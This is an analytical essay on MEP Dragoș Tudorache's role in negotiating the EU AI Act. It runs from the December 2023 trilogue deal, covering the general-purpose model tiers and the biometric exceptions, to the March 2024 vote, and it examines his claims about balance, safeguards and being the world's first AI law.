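# Dragoș Tudorache on the EU AI Act: the December 2023 deal, the March 2024 vote and what he said was left to do

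## Tudorache's role and the disputes left open before the final talks

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a European Union law that sets rules for AI according to the risk it poses. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, was one of the two members of the European Parliament who negotiated it with the EU's national governments. He defended it in public when the final negotiation ended on 8 December 2023 and when Parliament voted on it on 13 March 2024.

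Tudorache, a lawyer, became a judge in Romania in 1997, according to the OECD's *Dragoș Tudorache*. He then ran legal departments for international missions in Kosovo, worked for the European Commission, and served in the Romanian government between 2015 and 2017, including as interior minister. He won a seat in the European Parliament in 2019, became a vice-president of the liberal Renew Europe group and chaired a special committee on AI. In the second half of 2022 he told CSIS, a Washington think tank, in *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, that an article he read as interior minister had drawn him to the subject, and that he did not know "that much about the technicalities of AI". Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU's regulation of AI* traces his interest to 2015 and to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.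 When the Commission proposed the AI Act, he asked to be rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiators. He took the role for the Civil Liberties Committee, alongside Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who was rapporteur for the Internal Market Committee.

### How the EU makes a law, and what a rapporteur decides

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, could propose the law. Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to adopt an identical text. In this process, the two first settle their own positions. Their negotiators then meet in closed sessions called trilogues, which the Commission also attends. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments, and in autumn 2023 that was Spain.

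The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, as *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) explains, yet the three institutions held 973 of them between 2019 and 2024. A trilogue deal is provisional. Parliament's committees hold a single vote on the whole deal, and then the full Parliament and the Council vote. Members can still propose amendments in the full Parliament, but if any pass, the text goes back to negotiation with the governments. In practice, most members face something close to a yes-or-no choice on what a small group has agreed.

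A rapporteur has a good deal of influence but little formal power. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, he drafts the report, acts as Parliament's spokesperson on the file and leads its team in the trilogues. "Shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups may join him, and a committee chair or vice-chair presides over the team. He cannot commit Parliament to anything. He negotiates on a mandate, which for the AI Act was the set of amendments that the full Parliament adopted in June 2023, and the team must report back to the committee after each meeting. Tudorache described the drafting stage to CSIS as "carte blanche", although a majority of the political groups had to support the result.

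### Four tiers of risk

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by what people use it for, in a structure Tudorache described as a pyramid. The top tier covers uses that he thought Europe "should simply not have", such as software that manipulates people's behaviour through subliminal techniques. The second tier covers high-risk systems, such as a program that helps a bank judge loan applicants. The maker of such a program must document it, enter it in a European database and explain to users how it works. The Commission listed the high-risk uses in an annex so that the EU could revise the list as the technology changed. A third, smaller tier carries only transparency duties. The usual example is a deepfake, a synthetic image or recording that passes for a real one. All other AI has no new duties. Tudorache put this last group at 80 to 90 percent of all AI, and included in it software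 that checks industrial parts for rust, because it does not affect individuals' interests.

Tudorache wanted the makers of high-risk systems to check their own compliance, since outside certification would burden them. Others in Parliament wanted third-party checks for the extra guarantee. Both camps assumed that the requirements would become law.

The pyramid works only if somebody knows what a system is for. In 2022, Tudorache accepted that this left a company "regulation free" if it wrote general-purpose code and gave it no particular use. He said the duties would fall on whoever later trained the code and applied it to a purpose on the list.

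### From the 2021 proposal to Parliament's mandate

In May 2022, the two rapporteurs presented a draft that extended the list of high-risk uses and defined AI very broadly, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. Members proposed more than 3,300 amendments in response, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022). Parltrack, a site that tracks Parliament's records, lists 361 amendments on the file under Tudorache's name.

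One dispute was over how to define AI. Some members wanted a broad definition, with the lists of uses limiting what the law covered, while others wanted a narrow one so that companies could tell whether the law applied to them. Tudorache preferred to stay close to the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so that Europe's partners could share it. He had hoped to finish Parliament's work by the end of 2022, but when Table.Media (2023) interviewed him in March 2023, he was still explaining how he wanted to define AI and why the discussion was so difficult.

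The governments had moved faster. They settled the Council's position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most politicians had thought about the chatbot. Fortune (2023) noted that the 2021 proposal mentioned chatbots only once, to give them "minimum transparency obligations", and did not deal with general-purpose systems. By March, *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) described lawmakers rethinking the plan. Two German members had already given speeches in Parliament that ChatGPT drafted.

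Tudorache and Benifei first tried to fit the new systems into the risk pyramid. According to Bird & Bird's *Artificial intelligence*, they proposed classing AI that writes complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. The political groups then postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April 2023 to reconsider. The text that went to the committees on 11 May contained separate rules for foundation models, then the term for models that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Providers that broke these rules could be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. Tudorache said in Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* that the negotiators had looked at the penalties in the EU's other recent digital laws and tried to match them.

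In May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the French government, then chairing the Council, had itself proposed rules for foundation models regardless of their use, according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. But Tudorache said in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that the governments had concluded in autumn 2022 that it was too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. "I think the reality has changed since the fall," he added, guessing that quite a few governments agreed.

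On 13 June 2023, the day before the full Parliament voted, Tudorache focused his speech on whether this was the right time to regulate AI, which he said was the question he had heard most in four years. In the transcript, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), his answer is a firm yes. He said that AI's impact was profound, that Parliament had prepared, and that "hoping that companies will self-regulate is not enough". He promised start-ups a network of "sandboxes", where they could test products under a regulator's eye. He rejected mass surveillance, social scoring (ranking citizens by their behaviour) and predictive policing, saying "That's what China does, not us." Because millions of small companies and hundreds of millions of individuals might use foundation models, he argued, the models had to be safe and their makers had to be open about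 the copyrighted material in their training data. He claimed "overwhelming consensus among all political groups" for these rules.

Axel Voss, a German member from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), did not share Tudorache's satisfaction with the bill as a whole. In the same debate, he complained of proposals driven by fear and asked how Europe was supposed to catch up with the world's leaders in AI. But Tudorache's claim of consensus on foundation models held up well, and Voss himself later provided some of the evidence for it.

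### Three disputes in October 2023

On the eve of the 24 October trilogue, Tudorache told Fleming-Jones which questions still divided the institutions (*EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*, 2023).

Tudorache began with the disputes over policing. The governments wanted an exemption for national security, and more freedom for law enforcement to use high-risk systems and to identify people by their faces in public places. Parliament wanted a hard ban on facial recognition in public places. In June, Benifei had argued that the cameras had no proven benefit for citizens' safety but carried proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error, above all for women, children and people who are not white. But the EPP and others in Parliament thought a ban on police use went too far, and Tudorache acknowledged that he had to bring back something they could vote for. He expected the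 negotiators to settle all the police questions as one package.

Tudorache could not see "any scenario" in which the rules on foundation models disappeared from the law. He expected the negotiators to narrow the rules to fewer models, because that term had come to include small ones, and said his side was looking for technical criteria to identify the powerful ones. He said ChatGPT would "for certain" still be covered.

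The last dispute was over governance, meaning who enforces the law and how strictly. The Commission had left enforcement to national authorities. Tudorache had argued against that since 2022, citing the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, under which different national regulators gave companies different answers. Twenty-seven separate authorities would also struggle to compete with the private sector for experts. He proposed a central European body, with every member state on its board and seats for companies and users. He described the governments' resistance as a matter of degree, because Parliament had gone further than they anticipated, for instance on the size of fines.

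He was less worried about a fourth question: which systems in the high-risk sectors could be exempt from the high-risk duties. He thought the negotiators could finish in one more trilogue, in mid-November.

### The November revolt over foundation models

It did not, because of the dispute he had sounded most certain about. Negotiators had been moving towards a tiered approach, with basic transparency for all foundation models and stricter duties for the most powerful. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* describes this approach as already agreed in a trilogue. Then France and Germany pushed back, and Parliament's members walked out of a meeting with the governments' representatives. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) began to circulate in Brussels.

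The three governments rejected both the tiers and any "un-tested norms" for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do, its limits, and its results in studies of bias and in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could create them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting themselves and a new impact assessment supported sanctions.

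They mainly argued that the law should govern applications of AI because the risk lies there and not in the technology. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that this was necessary to play "in the top AI league worldwide", according to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023). The governments also feared for their own companies, chiefly Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, warned that very large firms could comply with heavy rules that smaller ones might not manage. The governments also objected to the tiers because customers might trust smaller European providers less if strict rules bound only the big American ones.

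Cédric O, a former digital minister under President Macron, part-owned and advised Mistral and had said that the Act could "kill" the company. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, considered commercial interest the likelier motive. That motive would not make the argument about applications wrong, and Tudorache was poorly placed to dismiss the argument because he had told his Washington audience a year earlier that the maker of general code should be free of regulation until someone gave the code a risky purpose.

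Other businesses were now building on a few models on a larger scale. Supporters of binding rules held that some harms arise before anyone uses a model. More than 50 experts and institutions had signed a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, which gave the example of privacy violations in gathering training data. Rules on applications come too late to prevent those. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued against the proposed substitute for binding rules because companies can ignore a voluntary code, as X (formerly Twitter) had shown by leaving the EU's code on disinformation, and model cards were already common and relied on the developer's own assessment. Benifei responded to the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, that week by saying, "We cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (Fortune, 2023).

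Voss, who had been sceptical in June, now called the three governments' proposal unacceptable. He wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and duties to share information, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". This was probably the most damaging reply, because it showed that the two sides differed little over what developers should disclose. They disagreed over whether a regulator could punish a company that refused, and a "mandatory" code without penalties did little to address that.

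With the three governments opposed, binding rules on foundation models had no prospect of winning a qualified majority, the weighted majority that the Council needs to pass a law, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). On 19 November, the Commission proposed a compromise of documentation and official monitoring for the most powerful models, plus a non-binding code of conduct. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, had already called a similar offer "an absolute no go". Benifei had raised the option of leaving the details to a future AI body and later implementing rules, but made clear that he did not want it. The next trilogue was due on 6 December, and the European elections of June 2024 left little time for another attempt if it failed.

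## The negotiation of 6 to 8 December 2023 and the deal he defended

The final trilogue began in Brussels at 3pm on Wednesday 6 December 2023, with 21 issues still open, according to Social Europe's *The AI Act*. At 5:30 the next morning, Parliament's side told Table.Media that the talks had reached an impasse. When the talks paused at 1pm on Thursday, after 22 hours, the negotiators had a provisional agreement on foundation models, open-source models and governance, but not on law enforcement. Spain, negotiating for the governments, had proposed a compromise on law enforcement that could not win a majority in Parliament, according to the Euractiv summary in apDC's *AI Act, Product Liability Directive, Platform Workers’ Rulebook reach political agreement* (2023). The exhausted officials called a recess. One participant thought nothing was unresolved and another vehemently disagreed, according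 to Table.Media's *Trilogue on AI Act goes into extra time* (2023).

The negotiators came back at 9am on Friday and spent the day on police use of face recognition, moving between technical meetings and separate rooms where each side studied the other's proposals. Shortly before midnight, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, tweeted "Deal!" Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, told Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that some sources were too tired to remember details they had discussed twelve hours earlier.

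Reports of how long the negotiation took range from 36 hours to "nearly 40". The two sessions, of 22 hours and a little under 15, add up to just under 37 hours, the figure in the Commission's copy of Breton (2023), *The European AI Act is here!*. Euractiv counted 36 hours. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who followed the bill for Tudorache's group, counted 38, as does Breton's *Historic!*, another copy of the commissioner's statement. The figures probably differ because of rounding and because people stopped counting at different times. They all leave out the 20-hour break. Including it, the trilogue lasted about 57 hours.

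Tudorache, Benifei and Breton then gave a press conference with Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who had negotiated for the governments. Artigas said the negotiators had settled every political issue and the text had "no loopholes", according to Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions*. But the text was not yet complete. Bertuzzi said the two sides had not agreed on the wording of some articles, and he expected at least four more weeks of technical work.

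Tudorache's written statement that night therefore described a political deal whose legal wording was not yet final. The statement appeared in two slightly different versions, one in Renew Europe's press release and one in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In both, he said the EU was the first in the world to regulate AI, and that the Act would ensure that large models did not present systemic risks and offered "strong safeguards" against "any abuses of technology by public authorities". He also said it protected small companies and vulnerable sectors of the economy, and strengthened Europe's capacity to innovate.

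### Two tiers for general-purpose models

The negotiators adopted the name general-purpose AI models for what they had been calling foundation models, and divided them into two tiers. Every provider has to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the content it used for training. The documentation is partly for the benefit of other companies, which need to know what they are building on. Providers of models with systemic risk must do more:

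- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming);
- assess the systemic risks and mitigate them;
- report serious incidents to the Commission;
- protect the model against cyberattacks;
- report on its energy efficiency.

France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but the deal used codes only as a supplement. A provider in the upper tier may rely on a code of practice to show that it complies until the EU publishes technical standards. Agence Europe concluded that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, although a day earlier it had placed the deal close to the Commission's November compromise. Either description fits, because the two sides had been divided in November over whether a regulator could punish a company that refused to cooperate. The deal allowed fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching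 the Act's obligations. Tudorache had said in October that he could not see these rules disappearing from the law, and the deal kept them.

He also got much of what he wanted on governance. The negotiators created an AI Office inside the Commission to oversee the models, with a panel of independent experts to advise it. National authorities kept the job of policing the market for other AI systems, so oversight was less centralised than it would have been under the body he had argued for.

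The dividing line between the tiers is the amount of computation that went into training. A model falls into the upper tier by default if its training took more than 10^25 operations. (Agence Europe described this as a measure of computing speed, but it is a total, like the distance a car has covered.) A common rule of thumb for estimating it is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

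Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The six comes from training, where the computer does roughly two operations per parameter for each token to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. At 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. A smaller model can also exceed it if its developer trains it on enough text.

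This was the kind of technical criterion Tudorache had sought in October to identify the powerful models. Computation suits that purpose fairly well because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on how to measure a model's abilities. But that does not explain why the threshold is 10^25 rather than something lower. Breton said only that the negotiators had "carefully calibrated" the approach to avoid an excessive burden.

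Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, thought the threshold was too high. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), written two days after the deal, Hacker estimated that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded it. GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard did not, although Hacker thought they already posed systemic risks. Tudorache had promised that ChatGPT would "for certain" still be covered. It was, but by Hacker's estimate the version that ran on GPT-3.5 had only the lower tier's duties, which Hacker called "toothless" because they included nothing on cybersecurity or safety testing.

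Hacker wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 operations, which would bring in models with as few as 11 billion parameters if they were trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hacker argued that it is cheaper to fix a fault once in the model than repeatedly in the products other companies build on it. Hacker cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank, that estimated compliance at the 10^24 level would cost roughly 1 percent of a model's development costs, which Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford. Hacker was stricter about open-source models, which the deal largely exempted below the threshold. Anyone who can download a model can remove its safety layers, so Hacker would have banned open release for some models from as little as 10^23 operations.

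This seems a good objection to the deal as it stood in December 2023, but part of it was likely to weaken over time. A fixed threshold covers more models as developers use more computation for training. It doesn't cover a model that becomes dangerous through better methods while staying below the threshold, so the Commission would have to use its power to adjust the criteria to include such a model. France also wanted a review, but it worried that the rules would hold back competitive European models. When the governments' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, France asked for a reassessment of the threshold as one of its conditions, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported.

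Hacker called the upper tier's duties "fairly comprehensive and good", but they do less than Tudorache claimed in his statement. They sensibly require a provider to look for systemic risks and reduce them, though this cannot ensure that no such risks remain.

### The biometric compromise

Parliament had gone into the talks with a complete ban on live face recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places. It came out with a ban that has exceptions. According to Parliament's summary of the deal, police may identify people live in order to:

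- search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and present terrorist threat;
- find or identify a person suspected of one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery.

A judge must authorise the use in advance, and it must be limited in time and place. Eunews (2026) lists the same three purposes in the rules that have applied since 2 February 2025, but notes that either a judicial or an independent authority may give the authorisation, which is slightly looser than what Parliament announced.

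The governments had asked for more in a draft they put forward during the trilogue, which Henning published in *The Member States’ Wish List*. Its list of crimes had 19 entries, including computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods. It would have let the police start first in urgent cases and ask a judge within 48 hours. It would also have let the authorities use biometric data to sort people by race, religion or sexual orientation where there was a direct link to a specific crime. Parliament appears to have defeated that demand, but it gave way on emotion recognition. It had wanted a ban in workplaces, schools, policing and border control, and the deal covers only workplaces and schools.

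Tudorache's role in this is not entirely clear. Citing Euractiv, Henning writes that he seemed to support the governments' demands for at least some of the talks, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, whose party governed Spain. Tudorache's co-rapporteur, Benifei, opposed the demands. Parliament's team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions. Henning's account is second-hand, but it fits Tudorache's admission in October that he needed a deal the centre-right could vote for. If it is right, he was more willing than Benifei to trade away part of Parliament's mandate.

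Breton told the press conference that this was "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Access Now, a digital rights group, replied that a ban with three exceptions was a guidebook for using the technology. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups, conceded that the conditions were narrower than the governments had wanted, but said the EU had for the first time taken steps to legalise live face recognition in public. Amnesty International EU accused all three institutions of having "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance".

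Patrick Breyer, a German member from the Pirate Party, made a more specific argument in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*. He noted that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed crimes. Any of them might be in any city on any day, so a government could use the exceptions to justify permanent surveillance of any public space. Tudorache's side told the press conference that each exception would need a basis in national law and that police could use it only where strictly necessary. A country that passes no such law keeps the ban, and a judge who takes "limited in time and location" seriously should refuse a permanent camera. But both protections depend on each country's government and courts. Breyer was worried about the governments that would want to use the exceptions, and he named Hungary's.

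Hahn's criticism was more awkward for Tudorache because she belonged to his own group and had praised the deal the night it was agreed. On 9 December she told Reuters (2023) that Parliament had prevented biometric mass surveillance, although it could not get a complete ban against the "massive headwind" from the governments, of which only Germany's had supported one. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reported that by January she was calling the final text an "attack on civil rights".

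The rule on recorded footage had changed. This matters because, as Bertuzzi explained, if police need a judge's permission to identify people live but not from a recording, they can record for a minute and then watch the recording. Parliament had announced on 8 December that police would use identification from recordings "strictly" to search for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. In the full text, which the Council had drafted by 22 December, Hahn found that police could use this kind of identification without court approval. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* said that the limit to serious crimes had also gone, and that a vague link to the "threat" of a crime might now be enough. Breyer also complained that police could use it for petty offences, and gave the example of a city using face recognition to remove homeless people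 for trespassing.

Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of campaign groups, mainly blamed the governments, especially France's, but also blamed Parliament's lead negotiators for failing to stop them. The coalition had regarded the original limit as a real improvement because police in the member states were already using recordings with few restrictions. Tudorache could not have known on 8 December that the safeguard would be weakened, but he was one of the two people responsible for defending it over the following weeks. Austria's government was also concerned, and attached a statement about the biometric rules and police exceptions when it approved the text in February.

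On the night of the deal, the Associated Press asked Benifei whether it included everything he wanted. He answered that "we had to accept some compromises but overall very good", according to Michigan Public's *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023). This is a more accurate description than Tudorache's. Some of the safeguards are strong, but they do not protect citizens against "any" abuse by public authorities. The Act does not apply to national security, and Bertuzzi thought the exemption was broader than the one in the EU treaties. Police and migration agencies register their high-risk systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see. In an emergency, police can use a high-risk tool that has not yet passed its checks.

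The ban on predictive policing, which Renew Europe listed among its successes, has a similar gap. Tudorache had told Parliament in June that predictive policing was what China did. The deal forbids using personal traits to predict that an individual will commit a crime, but police may still analyse aggregate crime data. EDRi judged that most predictive systems would remain legal.

### First in the world, and good for business

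Tudorache said the EU was "the first in the world" to regulate AI, but China already had rules for AI, as Bertuzzi pointed out. Bertuzzi called the Act the first such law in the Western world. Benifei more carefully called it the first "horizontal" legislation, meaning a single law for AI across all sectors.

In the Renew version of his statement, Tudorache added that the rules on high-risk systems protected the health, safety and fundamental rights of "everybody in the EU". The deal added a requirement that organisations using certain high-risk systems, including banks and insurers, assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. It also let citizens complain and ask for an explanation of decisions that affect their rights. But other parts of the deal make "everybody" hard to defend. Negotiators let a developer exempt its own system from the duties, even if it is on the high-risk list,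 by concluding that it does not pose a significant risk. This question had worried Tudorache least in October. According to Access Now, Parliament's own Legal Service had given a negative opinion of the idea. Access Now also objected that migrants would have less protection than other people.

The deal gave small companies the sandboxes that Tudorache had promised in June and let them test products in real-world conditions. Hahn said that businesses that build ChatGPT into their own systems would avoid unnecessary burdens. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, disagreed. It said the negotiators had put speed before quality and warned of "potentially disastrous consequences for the European economy" as a result. Hacker thought that sensible rules would not deter innovation but would not produce it either. He wanted the EU to announce billions of euros for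 computing power, chips and research alongside the Act. Without money on that scale, Tudorache could only hope that the law would strengthen Europe's capacity "to lead in the field of AI", as he claimed it did.

He did not name the "vulnerable sectors" that the Act would protect. Publishing and the arts are the most likely candidates, since the copyright duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, and the French culture ministry's concern for rights holders was one reason France eventually accepted the deal.

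## The March 2024 vote and his case for the Act as a model for the world

The governments' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, although Germany, France, Italy and Austria had had doubts. On 30 January Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, who had opposed binding rules on models in November, announced that Germany would support the deal, because the liberal FDP, part of the governing coalition, had dropped its objections. France held out longer, almost until the ambassadors met. It agreed after it obtained regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and an explanatory passage on business secrets to go with the copyright rules, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

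The deal passed more easily in Parliament. The two lead committees approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Tudorache joked about the long December negotiation that "we did not deserve to suffer so much" (Baccini, 2024, *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). The full Parliament had expected to vote in April but passed the Act on 13 March, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

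When members voted, the EU's legal experts had not yet validated or translated the text. Members accepted the corrected version on 24 April by raising no objections, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of 'AI Act' approved by MEPs* (2024). The Council adopted it unanimously on 21 May, according to JURIST's *EU officially approves world's first landmark AI legislation* (2024). European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2024) dates the signature to 13 June and publication to 12 July. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it did not yet require companies to do anything. The bans would apply from 2 February 2025 and most other rules from 2 August 2026, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024).

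### The speech of 12 March

Tudorache made his main case for the law in the debate on 12 March, the day before the vote. According to the European Parliament's verbatim record, he thanked the Commission for proposing it "when no one else around the world was actually looking at this option". He said he would have thanked the Council too, but nobody from it was there. He then said that the EU had delivered: "No ifs, no buts, no later."

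Tudorache argued that the rules had "forever attached to the concept of artificial intelligence" the fundamental values on which European societies rest. With that alone, he said, the Act had "nudged the future of AI in a human-centric direction", in which people control the technology and use it for discoveries, economic growth and social progress. He spent much of the rest of the speech on the work still to do, which was to put the law into practice, link the new AI Office with similar bodies abroad, and prepare for artificial general intelligence. He finished by speaking "not as a politician, but as a parent" who now felt more confident about his children's future.

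Most people probably know the speech from press releases, which reworded it. The European Parliament's release presents its quotation as what he said in the debate, but there the EU has only "linked" AI to fundamental values. It omits the word "forever" and his claim that attaching those values to AI had by itself changed the technology's direction. The release from Renew Europe, his political group, includes both and adds a stronger claim, in which Tudorache calls attaching the values "perhaps the most important accomplishment of the AI Act". Neither release includes his remarks about AGI or his children.

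Tudorache seems to have meant that attaching values to AI in a law on this scale would steer the technology by changing what developers, buyers and other governments think is acceptable, before any regulator has fined anyone. The Act could also steer AI through the market. Anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU will have to reduce its risks, keep logs of its use and make sure that humans can oversee it. A developer that builds these features for European customers may find it simpler to build them in for everyone. But this market effect depends on enforcement, and in March 2024 the first duties were almost a year away, so it doesn't fit his words "with that alone".

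That may well be true, but it is very hard to test because nobody can observe what developers would have done without the Act. "Nudged" is suitably modest, but "forever" is too strong, because legislators can amend the Act, and the EU did so less than two years after it entered into force.

### "Absolutely, yes"

Tudorache spoke again at the end of the debate. He said the negotiators had faced three questions for three years: whether they had found the right balance between protection and innovation, whether citizens had the right safeguards against the technology's risks and against abuse by governments and bad actors, and whether the law could cope with the speed at which AI was changing. His answer to all three was "absolutely, yes."

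He made a mistake in defending the safeguards. Among Parliament's achievements he listed "additional prohibitions" on elections, migration and border management. Parliament's press release lists those areas as high-risk, not banned. Cornelia Ernst, a German member of the Left group, had complained earlier in the same debate that the Act lacked bans on AI in migration and at borders. Tudorache was probably summarising from memory and confused the prohibited and high-risk tiers of his pyramid. The mistake made the law sound stricter than it was, and the exceptions for police face recognition already made an unqualified "yes" hard to defend.

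He gave Euronews (2024) his reasons for the third answer. He said the duties were technology-neutral, so a duty to be transparent would stay relevant "no matter how complex the algorithms will become". He added that the negotiators had "deliberately left open" the annex of high-risk uses. This addresses new uses well, but new capabilities less well, because the threshold of 10^25 operations is not technology-neutral. In his opening speech, Tudorache called the Act only "a first answer" to the questions that AI more intelligent than humans would raise.

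The first answer, on innovation, met the most resistance, including from people who voted for the law. Voss said in the debate that such a law would be right for a leading AI nation, which Europe was not. He warned the EU not to become the world's *Knöllchen-Behörde*, the office that hands out parking tickets. His practical complaint was about the wording, and he wanted the AI Office to clear up the uncertainties quickly, work out where the Act overlapped with other laws, and ensure it meant the same thing in every member state. He also wanted substantial help for small and medium-sized companies. He voted in favour, but said that developers would "often not know how to comply" or whom to ask, according to Science|Business' *As the AI Act becomes law, concern about its impact spreads* (2024).

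Kai Zenner, who ran Voss's office, told Andrews in *European Parliament approves landmark AI Act, looks ahead to implementation* that the negotiators had never resolved some vague parts of the text, including the list of high-risk uses. He said this vagueness and the complicated governance system might lead smaller companies to avoid investing in AI altogether.

Tudorache had praised this same list for being open. I don't think the EU had to choose between a flexible list and a clear one, because companies can know today whether their products are on a list that is easy to extend later. Tudorache's claim would have been more definite if he had said the negotiators achieved both, but Zenner, who had followed the bill closely, thought they had not.

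BusinessEurope, the main federation of European employers, welcomed the Act's risk-based structure and a single set of rules in place of diverging national laws. But BusinessEurope (2024) worried that the Act left so much to secondary legislation and guidance that there were "significant questions about legal certainty", which matters when companies decide where to invest. The federation also wanted Europe to support companies that innovate, not only those that can afford to deal with the bureaucracy.

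Svenja Hahn spoke for Tudorache's own group, so her version of the complaint is harder to discount than that of business lobbies, which have an obvious interest in lighter rules. In December she had said that small companies building on models like ChatGPT would escape unnecessary burdens. In March she told Parliament that bureaucracy and uncertainty remained, and that big technology companies would cope with them more easily. That is because working out what an unclear law requires costs roughly the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand. Tudorache had made the same point in 2021 when, according to TU Delft's *EU sets the standard for "human-centred" AI*, he called for unambiguous rules so that the law would not hold back innovation.

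He had some support for his view. Small companies would get access to sandboxes and face lower fines, and in January the Commission had announced a package meant to bring €4 billion of public and private money into generative AI by 2027. Zenner also thought that, on some points, an imperfect text was better than none, provided the EU did not leave it unchanged for many years. But these points support a much more conditional answer than "absolutely, yes". Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act*, published just before the vote, was more accurate in saying that nobody yet knew whether the Act would encourage responsible use of AI or smother innovation.

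### Was the EU first?

Tudorache claimed that the EU had regulated AI before anybody else and that other countries would, or at least should, follow it. The first claim could be true even if the second were false.

In December, Tudorache had called the Act the first "real regulation for AI" in the world. In the March debate, Benifei called it the world's first binding law on AI, this time without the word "horizontal". China's earlier rules, which Bertuzzi had mentioned in December, contradict both claims. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes two sets of detailed, binding Chinese rules that were in force before Parliament settled its negotiating position.

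The earlier set, in force since 1 March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see in a news or video app. Users can switch the recommendations off, and can ask for an explanation if an algorithm has a major impact on their rights. Companies must protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The rules on "deep synthesis", in force since 10 January 2023, cover text, images, audio and video that algorithms generate or alter. Providers must watermark all such content, and label it conspicuously if it might mislead the public. China therefore required labels on deepfakes 14 months before Parliament voted for them. A defender of Tudorache could object that the 2022 rules never use the term "artificial intelligence", but that objection doesn't work for the deep synthesis rules.

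A third set of rules, for generative AI services offered to the public, took effect on 15 August 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. That was almost four months before the December deal.

China imposes real duties on companies, including mandatory security assessments and a public registry of algorithms. Bruegel's description of the Chinese approach as light-touch and friendly to business is therefore weak support for the word "real" in Tudorache's claim. A better defence is that the Chinese rules each cover one kind of application and were written largely to control online content, and even require companies to "actively transmit positive energy". The EU was still the first to pass a horizontal law, which is a considerable achievement even without the larger claim.

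Tudorache's statement on 12 March that nobody else was looking at regulation when the Commission made its proposal is closer to the truth. The Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021, and China published its first draft rules on 27 August. But Sheehan traces the Chinese rules to concerns that had been moving through the bureaucracy since 2017, so China was already looking at regulation when the Commission made its proposal.

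Kateřina Konečná, speaking for the Left group, questioned the value of being first. She said in the debate that it was better to come second than to signal to the world that spying on citizens was acceptable.

### Has anyone copied it?

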